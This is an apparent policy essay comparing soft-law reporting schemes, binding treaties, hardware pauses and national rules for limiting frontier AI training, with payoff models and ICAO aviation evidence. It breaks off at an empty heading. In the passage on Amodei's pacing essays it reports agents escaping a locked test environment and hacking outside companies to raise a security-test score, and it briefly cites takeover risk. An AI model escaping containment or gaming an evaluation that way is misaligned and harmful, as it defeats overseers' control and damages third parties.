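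The Indian case is less encouraging for countries that lack the influence of the United States, because the group largely accepted what the United States had already done. Guzman and Meyer also expect this kind of informal amendment to work only if one state, or a few that agree, can lead the rest. For frontier AI, the United States and China might each propose a different limit, and cooperation could collapse as other governments chose between them.

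States can deal with uncertainty by giving a binding limit an end date instead of making it non-binding. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of international agreements, found that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when the future is less certain. A two-year treaty might reassure a government that fears being stuck with an outdated limit. The case for a non-binding limit is stronger if the facts could change within months, or if governments doubt that they could agree on a replacement in time.

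### What governments learn from the reasons

Information is one of the main benefits states gain from international institutions. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) traces this idea to the political scientist Robert Keohane, who also credited institutions with reducing uncertainty and the cost of making deals. Other governments might learn from satellite images that a large data centre is running. A departure report could also give the reason, which matters because different reasons call for different responses.

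Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom break agreements through deliberate defiance. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry out its promise, or the changes it has promised take time. They treat these explanations as legal defences, which other parties may accept or reject. They write about binding treaties, but governments could give the same explanations when they report departures from AI limits. One government might have left a teacher model out of its compute count because the guidance was unclear. Another might have no law that lets it stop a private company's training run. A clearer definition would help the first government and legal advice would help the second, but punishing them would not solve either problem.

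Governments are likely to often lack the means to comply with limits on AI. Chayes and Chayes contrast the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere with treaties on sulphur dioxide. Any government can refrain from testing its own bombs, but to reduce sulphur dioxide it has to change the conduct of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A limit on commercial training runs is more like a limit on sulphur dioxide, and a government may fail to meet it despite trying.

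Having to give reasons can also influence a decision before anyone makes it. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, State Department lawyers argued that the United States could not lawfully use force without the approval of the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike, though they do not claim it was decisive. An official who had to defend a training run in public might likewise ask the company for more safeguards first.

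Other governments learn little from an explanation they cannot check. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration tested parts of a missile-defence system while a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each test and concluded that it complied, usually because the item was too weak to work as a real component. But the unit's rules were classified, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the design limits its judgments relied on. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same argument from Moscow. A government that defended an AI run by citing secret safeguards would face the same difficulty.

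### When a government would rather report than hide

Trade agreements often contain an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a promise under set conditions. The theory is that governments can't foresee every domestic emergency when they sign, and without a lawful way out they might refuse to join, or cheat when an emergency came. Using the clause must be somewhat burdensome, or governments would use it whenever a promise became inconvenient. If it is too burdensome, they will ignore the clause and break the agreement anyway.

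Downs and colleagues describe a similar balance in trade, where leaders set penalties high enough to stop constant violations but low enough to allow some when the political need is great. They view this less favourably than supporters of escape clauses do. In their account, leaders want the leeway to satisfy industries seeking protection, often at consumers' expense.

In a notify-and-justify scheme, the report is the way out, and its cost includes criticism, awkward questions and whatever competitors learn from it. A small model, with invented numbers, shows how high that cost can go. A government gains *b* from a departure. It pays *c* if it reports the departure. If it hides the departure, it pays *k* if others find out, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected results are:

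- 0 if it keeps to the limit;
- *b* − *c* if it departs and reports;
- *b* − *pk* if it departs and hides.

The government prefers reporting a departure to hiding it when *c* is at most *pk*. It receives the gain *b* either way, so in this model a larger gain makes a government more likely to depart but no more likely to conceal the departure. The comparison follows Guzman and Meyer's account of cheating, in which a state weighs its short-term gain against the sanction multiplied by the chance of being caught.

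The table shows four cases, all with *b* = 5 and *k* = 10.

| Cost of reporting (*c*) | Chance of discovery (*p*) | Result of reporting | Result of hiding | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Depart and report |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | Depart and hide |
| 6 | 0.3 | −1 | 2 | Depart and hide |
| 6 | 0.6 | −1 | −1 | Keep to the limit |

In the first case, a hidden departure carries an expected penalty of 3 and a reported one carries a penalty of 2, so the government reports. In the second, poor detection cuts the expected penalty for hiding to 1, and the government keeps quiet. In the third, other governments take a tougher line and raise the penalty for an honest report to 6. The run still goes ahead, but they no longer hear about it. The same tougher line stops the run in the fourth case because the chance of discovery has doubled.

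Harsh treatment of honest reports therefore works only if unreported runs are likely to be detected. Governments that receive a report may be tempted to punish the sender. Doing so might discourage that run, but every other government would learn to hide the next one. Even a refusal to buy the reported model, on the pattern of the aviation rules, would raise *c*, while a confidential annex for technical details would lower it.

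The chance of detection also limits how much more harshly other governments can treat weak explanations than convincing ones. Suppose the penalty for reporting a departure is 1 with a convincing explanation and 4 with a weak one. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the expected penalty for hiding a departure is 3, so a government with a convincing explanation will report and one with a weak explanation will hide. The reports would then mostly cover well-justified departures and omit those that should cause the most concern.

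The model also supports combining a soft limit with a binding duty to report. Breaking a treaty generally damages a government's reputation more than breaking a soft promise, so a binding duty should raise *k* without making the departure itself illegal. If *k* were only 5 under a soft duty, the expected penalty at *p* = 0.3 would be 1.5, and the government in the first case would hide its run because it would lose 2 by reporting. If a binding duty raised *k* to 10, the expected penalty would be 3 and the government would report.

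Reporting can deter minor departures. At *c* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, a government that would gain only 1 keeps to the limit, because departing would leave it worse off whether it reported the departure or hid it. But reporting alone does not stop a departure whose gain exceeds *c*. A government that expects to gain 50 by overtaking a rival in AI will report the departure, accept the loss of 2 and go ahead. To deter it at *p* = 0.3, other governments would have to raise *c* to at least 50 and *k* to about 167, which would amount to an enforced ban.

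The model simplifies real decisions. Officials may disagree about the gains, and nobody can give a single value of *p* for every kind of AI departure. The model also leaves out harm to other countries. An honest report of a dangerous run may give them time to prepare, but they still face the danger.

### Whether good compliance only means that little was asked

Downs and colleagues were partly answering Chayes and Chayes, whom they place in a "managerial" school that prefers discussion and assistance to punishment. They accept that states usually comply with their agreements, but think this may be because states avoid agreements that would be hard to keep. They compare judging agreements by compliance to judging school orchestras by wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less and chooses easier music may make no more mistakes than before, but that does not show that rehearsals are useless.

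They define the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as the cuts deepen. If tariffs start at 100 percent, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanently ending cooperation can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why the success of a modest agreement is weak evidence that a demanding one would succeed.

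SALT II fits their argument. The two superpowers observed it without ratifying it, but Downs and colleagues calculate that its terms allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, in contrast, set demanding limits on warships, and several governments broke them. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced, and American officials failed to detect most of Japan's violations. In the terms of the small model, the gain from violating the treaty was high and the chance of discovery was low.

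A notify-and-justify scheme for AI could easily look successful only because its limit was too high to change what anyone did. If the largest run that any company planned was 10²⁷ FLOP and the body advised a limit of 10²⁹, every government would comply and none would have a departure to report.

Supporters can reply that their scheme doesn't need high compliance. Under a strict limit, a steady flow of explained departures would show that the limit was difficult to meet, and other governments would learn where it caused problems. If each government filed its developers' plans before the body chose a limit, anyone could later measure the limit's depth, meaning how much it changed developers' behaviour, by comparing those plans with the runs that took place. However, companies could exaggerate their plans and claim credit for cancelling runs they had never intended to start.

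Modest agreements can also grow. Chayes and Chayes write that a looser agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but expect further progress to depend on stronger penalties as the gains from cheating rise. This happened in world trade, where procedures for punishing violations became faster and more automatic as commitments deepened.

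The history of oil pollution at sea supports both sides. Between 1954 and 1978, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes could cite this as evidence that making violations visible is important. Downs and colleagues answer that visibility worked because a shipowner who failed inspection stood to lose a lot of money.

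Downs and colleagues also concede two points that support the case for soft limits. They acknowledge that some deep arms agreements have had little provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union partly explains their success. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For AI, such changes could help or hinder cooperation. A serious accident might persuade governments that restraint was in their own interest, but cheaper chips would make it easier to exceed a limit, much as the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons has strained efforts to stop their spread.

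A non-binding scheme will not necessarily develop into a binding one. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding law can undermine each other as well as work together. A government that opposed an AI treaty could cite its honest reports under the guidance as proof that no treaty was needed, and could keep doing so as long as other governments accepted its explanations.

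## The cases for binding treaties and for national rules

Supporters of binding treaties and of national rules both doubt that non-binding limits would restrain a government with a lot to gain from ignoring them. Neither group has yet persuaded the US or Chinese government.

### Irreversible harm and hidden departures

The argument for a treaty starts from the risk of irreversible harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that AI systems able to take power from people permanently could plausibly cause human extinction, while humanity could probably survive the other dangers of advanced AI, even if they were catastrophic. The paper argues that halting development is the only acceptable protection against such systems.

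If that is right, a good average record of compliance offers little reassurance. Suppose governments allow 20 runs above an advisory limit and give reasons for each that others find plausible. If each run carries an independent 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Other governments would have read all 20 reports in advance but would have had no right to stop any of the runs.

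Treaty supporters also doubt that rivals will hold back on trust alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Both countries benefit if they both hold back, but either would be exposed if it did so alone. The pause therefore holds only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly resumed development.

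That time can shrink even if nobody cheats, because compute keeps growing during the pause. Suppose a government using a fixed share of its chips would need twelve months of secret training to gain a decisive lead. If its stock of chips doubled every year, it would need roughly six months after one year of the pause and three months after two. A rival that took five months to detect the training and respond would be in time at the start of the pause but too late two years into it.

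Defenders of soft law can reply that making the limit binding would not give the rival any more time, because that depends on how soon it learns of a departure. A duty to report 60 days before training would give it early warning. However, a government planning a secret breakout would not file a notice, so the rival would need verification under either kind of agreement. Treaty supporters can argue that governments are unlikely to open their data centres to inspectors without a firm promise from the other side.

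### A treaty that pauses models when they fail their tests

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with two triggers. Training above a compute threshold would bring a developer under compulsory oversight, and a finding of unacceptable risk would then require the state to ensure the developer paused. They call the treaty conditional because a developer could cross the threshold as long as its model passed the required checks.

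National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set and revise the threshold. They would also test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. An institute would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It could ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the developer has kept the risks below a set level. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used.

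The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined. In the invented example, Country A could decide for itself whether to go ahead with its run, but under the conditional treaty an institute's finding could oblige it to stop.

But the institute might be Country A's own. Each institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own jurisdiction, and the others would then have to recognise its results. In that case, foreign governments would still have to trust the state where the developer is based. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

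The tests are still immature. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's results, and the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The effect of inconclusive tests therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. They would let most models through if regulators had to prove danger, but could keep most models paused if developers had to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards putting the burden on developers, since they require that the institute be convinced.

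A defender of soft law could adopt the same tests and publish the results with each departure report. The scheme would then lack only the duty to pause, which governments would probably resist most. Defenders can also cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors. Scholefield and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from it, that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. They also accept that the public and policymakers may act only after concrete harm, and they would begin with audits and incident reports that countries can introduce without a treaty.

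### Treaties that ban large training runs

Other drafts would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, regardless of test results. Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil sets its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's, and would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review that threshold.

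These limits are so strict that under Bilge's draft, even the joint laboratory could not build a model much larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A ban on large training runs also needs other rules to support it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would move all but the smaller clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that made AI more capable in general or helped developers spread training across many sites. People could keep using existing models, which the regime treats as safe enough.

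The restriction on research would keep better methods from undermining the compute limit, but it is the most intrusive part of the regime. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists could pursue, and secret research can need far fewer chips than a secret frontier training run. An advisory body could instead lower its limit as methods improved, but it might not learn of an improvement until someone had used it.

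### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed using chips to enforce a pause, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training. Some of these chips could have the design and weights of an approved model built into their circuits. Owners would gradually retire the older chips.

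In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. The three, who all worked on the proposal, would allow training-capable chips in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for research that its sponsors declare openly.

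The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. The pause would also slow the loss of response time that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes, because neither country could keep adding training chips. However, a cheater would still benefit from better algorithms.

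Existing chips are a weak point because governments would have to find and register nearly all of them. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists and that American and Chinese leaders might lose patience. Their plan assumes that both countries want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part.

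Eichengreen and colleagues respond to the objection that states would cheat by arguing that governments are playing a repeated game, in which a quick gain can lead to larger losses later. An example with invented payoffs shows when this argument holds. Each month, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government, and secret cheating is worth 5 to the cheat. Once the cheating is discovered, both sides race openly, which is worth 1 a month to each. If a government values each month at 90 percent of the month before, cheating for *n* months is better than restraint only if 0.9ⁿ is below 0.5. Restraint is therefore the better choice if cheating would be discovered within six months.

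The result changes if a side can gain a permanent lead by cheating. Suppose that lead is worth 4 a month even after the cheating is discovered. Cheating then yields more than restraint in every month, so later losses cannot deter it. The repeated game supports a pause only if the other side can detect the cheating and respond before the lead becomes permanent.

Defenders of soft law can object that a pause built into hardware would be slow to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake, because manufacturers would have to change what their factories make. They could propose a smaller step, that governments report their output of training-capable chips and explain any increase. Rivals would then know how quickly their response time was shrinking, though the reports would not prevent this.

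### National law and Amodei's waiting period

Any international limit on companies needs domestic law behind it, because no international body can order a company to stop training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with domestic regulation. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also presents domestic regulation as more promising than international restraint, though it is fairly pessimistic about both.

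In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes starting with national rules, which an international agency would harmonise and monitor. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would give governments a reason to pass such rules, while being asked to explain departures from non-binding limits might not.

The most prominent supporter of national rules is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July that alarmed him, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside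 companies to improve their score on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which need not follow a strict order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

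*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel, is mainly about legislation. Amodei calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

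The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the automated loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study the model. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

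Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and Finke cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it has averaged seven months since 2023. A 90-day wait is about a quarter of a twelve-month lead and half of a six-month one. The loss could be smaller, because a company could sell the model and do safety research in the meantime. But if two successive American models each lost three months while Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead could disappear.

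Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute as a way to control the general pace of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the levels, and the essay gives no figures. An international scheme based on capability would tend to lead to later departure reports than one based on compute, because nobody can measure a model's capability before training begins.

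The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June does use compute for a different purpose, to help decide which companies the law covers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the test as training above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Anthropic would review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute figure with a measure of capability.

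According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to chips. He also wants better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that nobody would control the officials in charge and that the leading companies would write rules to keep out competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but expects companies to be able to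 game their risk reports.

Defenders of soft law need not oppose any of this, since their own scheme depends on domestic law to make companies report. But they object that national rules alone give other governments little information. If the United States adopted a 90-day wait and then shortened it for one company, China might never learn why. A shared advisory limit would oblige the United States to explain the change. Supporters of national rules can answer that an explanation is of little use until there is a domestic rule to depart from, so domestic law should come first.

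### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump rejects the case for slowing down AI and opposes "globalist regulation", so he is unlikely to support a treaty. In September 2026 he argued that American law already bars companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He added that the United States had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China.

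A more developed version of his argument is that limits help whichever side takes them less seriously. An American company that exceeded a limit would risk exposure by its staff, the press or a lawsuit. If a rival's company faced less scrutiny, the same limit would restrain the American one more, even though the text treated both alike. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept the general concern. One of their criteria for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. They favour extending the American lead, partly to buy time for managing risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

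The United States may have more room to slow down than this argument implies. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That gap makes a brief American delay less dangerous, but it also gives China a reason to distrust any limit that preserves it.

China's official position is more favorable to coordination on safety. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper that cited the Xinhua News Agency. The newspaper did not report him endorsing a slowdown. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

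Chinese state media have been more hostile to Amodei's proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes Global Times calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A newspaper commentary is weaker evidence of policy than a statement by Xi or a ministry, but this one suggests that Beijing would find it hard to accept a slowdown that left American export controls in place.

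Whether China and the United States would accept a limit would depend in large part on what it froze. *AI breakout time*, a forum post about an enforceable pause, distinguishes between holding every company at its present level and letting the laggards catch up with the leader. China would have more reason to accept a limit that let its companies catch up, and the United States would have less.

Defenders of soft law can reply to Washington that an advisory limit leaves every decision with the American government, and to Beijing that it could exceed the limit and explain that it was catching up. These replies may help persuade both governments to join, but they also show how the scheme could fail. If China always justified its departures by the need to catch up, and the United States by the need to stay ahead, neither would learn much from the other's reports.

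The Institute for Progress, an American research group, recommends starting with something close to soft law. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither government would have to accept a cap first, but the guidelines would do little if they did not address who could train which AI systems.

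### Where the parties really disagree

All three groups could accept common definitions, safety tests and reports on training runs. They disagree partly about whether governments would report honestly when it mattered most. Amodei writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and a treaty supporter would say the same of governments. Even a cooperative company can hold back evidence. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld, for commercial reasons, much of the evidence behind an outside evaluation of its progress.

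They also differ over how much outsiders can observe. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A run that size would be hard to disguise as other work. If he is right, a large secret run is risky under either a treaty or an advisory limit. Internal use of a finished model could be much harder to detect, so good evidence about training runs would not settle the argument over deployment limits.

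Treaties and non-binding guidance differ less in how quickly they can be revised than is usually assumed. A treaty can let experts change its threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, and some researchers they cite want revisions as often as every couple of months. The main difficulty is that a government may refuse to be bound by a threshold that others can change without its agreement. Under guidance, it could let the change go through and then depart from it.

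### Whether soft law leads to binding law

Treaty supporters could accept advisory limits temporarily if they expected the limits to become binding. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think that non-binding agreements and declarations could help bring about later international agreements. In the past, some advisory texts have led to treaties and others have not.

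The rules on reporting nuclear accidents are an encouraging example of advice leading to a treaty. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued advisory guidelines on what governments should report after a release of radioactive material that might cross borders. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The guidelines gave negotiators a starting point, which helps explain why they worked so quickly. But the guidelines had not led Moscow to report the accident promptly, and governments found the political will for a treaty only after the disaster.

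Rules on trade in hazardous chemicals also went from voluntary to binding, but more slowly. From 1989, two United Nations bodies ran a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. Governments made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. By then officials had used it for years, so they knew roughly what they were agreeing to. A reporting scheme for AI could provide similar experience, but nine years would be a very long trial for frontier AI.

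Forests are a less encouraging case. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty before the 1992 Rio Earth Summit and instead adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2007 the United Nations adopted another non-binding text, and no global forest treaty has followed. These texts may have made a treaty seem less urgent, or they may only have reflected opposition that would have blocked one anyway, so the case does not prove that soft law displaced binding law.

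Shaffer and Pollack explain more clearly how the two can conflict, using the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization rules require countries to base food-safety restrictions on science, and they favour measures that follow the standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international food body. Codex standards had been voluntary, but governments fought harder over them once they could affect a trade case. The EU also promoted a separate treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, which gives more room for precaution. Each side favoured the forum and rules that suited its policy.

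Shaffer and Pollack conclude that soft and binding law tend to support each other when powerful states want broadly the same result, and to undermine each other when those states disagree about who should gain. By that test, notification of AI accidents suits a binding treaty better than limits on training do. The United States and China would both benefit from hearing about an AI system that had escaped control, whereas a limit on training also affects which of them leads in AI.

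Drafters can make it harder for a government to use an advisory limit as an excuse to refuse a treaty. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also review, favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. They advise listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. A non-binding AI declaration could similarly commit governments to open treaty talks after a set number of unexplained departures. That commitment would also be non-binding, so a government that no longer wanted a treaty could depart from it.

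## Whether governments report and justify their departures

Governments often fail to report departures, even where a treaty obliges them to. Most of the evidence on reporting comes from aviation and health, where the duty has existed long enough for auditors and researchers to study it. Evidence on how well departures are justified comes mainly from company law, financial supervision and human-rights treaties.

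### Aviation: late and incomplete reports

ICAO's governing bodies have long been unhappy with how states report their differences from Standards. They had repeatedly found reporting "not entirely satisfactory", according to ICAO's *Note on the Notification of Differences and Form of Notification*, which set a deadline of March 2008 for one group of reports. By 2013, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* described it as "far from satisfactory".

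The best figures come from ICAO's safety audits. In the late 2010s, auditors asked each national aviation authority a standard set of 943 questions and marked an item unsatisfactory if the authority lacked documents to support its answer. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* (2019), which covers 2016 to 2018, reports that more than half of states still had no effective system for identifying their differences and notifying ICAO of them. ICAO called this a 20 percent improvement on the previous three years. More than 80 percent of states had difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in their national handbooks.

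These percentages describe systems, not the share of differences that states report. A country may file some reports without a proper system, or leave out an embarrassing difference despite having an excellent one. ICAO could calculate the share only if it had a complete list of existing differences, which the reports are supposed to provide.

Replies to ICAO's letters are easier to count. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker, 2018) gives the number of states, out of ICAO's 191 members at the time, that answered several letters about the annex on border formalities.

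| Subject of the letter | States that replied | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Newly adopted amendments to the annex | Fewer than 50 | Under 26% |
| Use of Interpol's database of stolen travel documents | 64 | 34% |
| A proposed amendment | 111 | 58% |
| Whether old passports that machines cannot read had expired by the deadline | 164 | 86% |

Only the first row concerns the ordinary duty to report compliance or differences after an amendment, and it has the lowest response. As a result, Thaker writes, ICAO does not know whether many states apply most of the annex. The passport letter contained one factual yes-or-no question. Seventeen governments admitted that old passports were still in circulation, and most of them gave a number or an end date. Nepal, for example, reported 1.5 million, with an end date of 2020.

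The comparison somewhat overstates the response to the passport letter, because ICAO sent that letter in December 2012 and was still receiving answers in November 2017. It counted replies to the letter about Interpol's database after only three months. Even so, a government can answer a narrow question far more easily than it can compare an entire annex with its own law.

#### Why the reports fall short

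ICAO attributes poor reporting mostly to confusion and lack of staff. The 2013 study found that ICAO's own documents were inconsistent about what counted as a difference, and that states struggled to keep up with frequent amendments. Some Standards could be read in more than one way, and translation into a national language added to the doubt. Of the states ICAO had audited, 52 percent had no formal training programme for the staff involved.

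Some states report too much. ICAO found that certain notices listed rules that expressed a Standard's intent in different words. Readers then have to pick out the differences that affect safety from harmless changes in wording.

Larger administrations also have trouble reporting differences. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)545* (2022), the EU drafted a standing procedure for agreeing its members' positions on aviation Standards and differences, partly because ICAO's deadlines and the number of differences each year made it hard to act in time. Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013) blamed reporting problems on a lack of training and clear instructions, and warned that errors in the published record could affect safety.

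These documents contain no accusation that a government hid a difference on purpose, but that is weak evidence that governments don't do so. ICAO's members approve its papers, and it is more comfortable for them to blame a lack of training than concealment. Also, when auditors find that a government has no system for reporting differences, they can't easily tell whether officials ever wanted one.

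ICAO itself caused some of the delay. It used to publish differences in printed supplements to each annex, and in some instances these appeared 8 to 45 months after an amendment took effect, with an average of 22 months. In 2013, most supplements were out of date. ICAO thought these delays and outdated supplements had probably made the information less valuable and discouraged states from reporting promptly.

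#### What electronic filing changed

In January 2011, ICAO copied information from the audit checklists of 153 states into an online filing system, and in April it asked the states to check and confirm the entries, according to ICAO's later training slides. Governments previously had to supply much the same information twice, once for audits and once under the Convention.

ICAO (2018) told officials that an entry counts as a notified difference only after the state validates the annex concerned. Until then, the entry remains part of the audit checklist and does not appear in the electronic supplement, so a government can complete most of the work without notifying anyone.

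Electronic filing seems to have produced more reports. The 2013 study recorded an increase in notified differences so large that ICAO's staff could not translate and publish them all promptly. But officials still had to decide what counted as a difference and get answers from other ministries. Practical problems remained in July 2025, when specialists from 15 European states attended a workshop on electronic filing for border formalities, according to ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025).

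The audits suggest that progress in aviation oversight in general has stalled. The average share of applicable audit questions that states answered satisfactorily rose from 63.91 percent at the end of 2015 to 67.68 percent at the end of 2018. At the end of 2024 it was 67.71 percent, according to ICAO (2025). These figures may not be strictly comparable, because the pandemic occurred between 2018 and 2024 and ICAO revised its audit methods.

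Audits also depend on the cooperation of the audited state. Between 2022 and 2024, governments asked to postpone about 30 percent of ICAO's security audits, often too late for ICAO to arrange a visit to another country instead.

#### Reasons in aviation reports

The Chicago Convention does not require states to give reasons for their differences, but ICAO's form has a "Remarks" field for reasons and any date by which the state plans to comply. The form also has three categories of difference: the national rule is stricter than the Standard, reaches the same goal by other means, or is less protective, which includes having no rule at all. An AI body could use the same categories to distinguish a government that had replaced a limit with another safeguard from one that had ignored it.

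An American filing on airport staff gives a substantial reason for a departure. ICAO wanted physical screening of employees. According to AAAE's *U.S. Files Difference on ICAO Staff Screening Requirements*, the US Transportation Security Administration replied that it treats such screening as only one layer of protection, alongside repeated background checks, random searches and other controls. Australia and Canada also filed differences. ICAO imposes no penalty for filing, but other governments could dispute whether the layers provide the same protection, and could demand extra measures from American airlines.

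### Health: travel restrictions in epidemics

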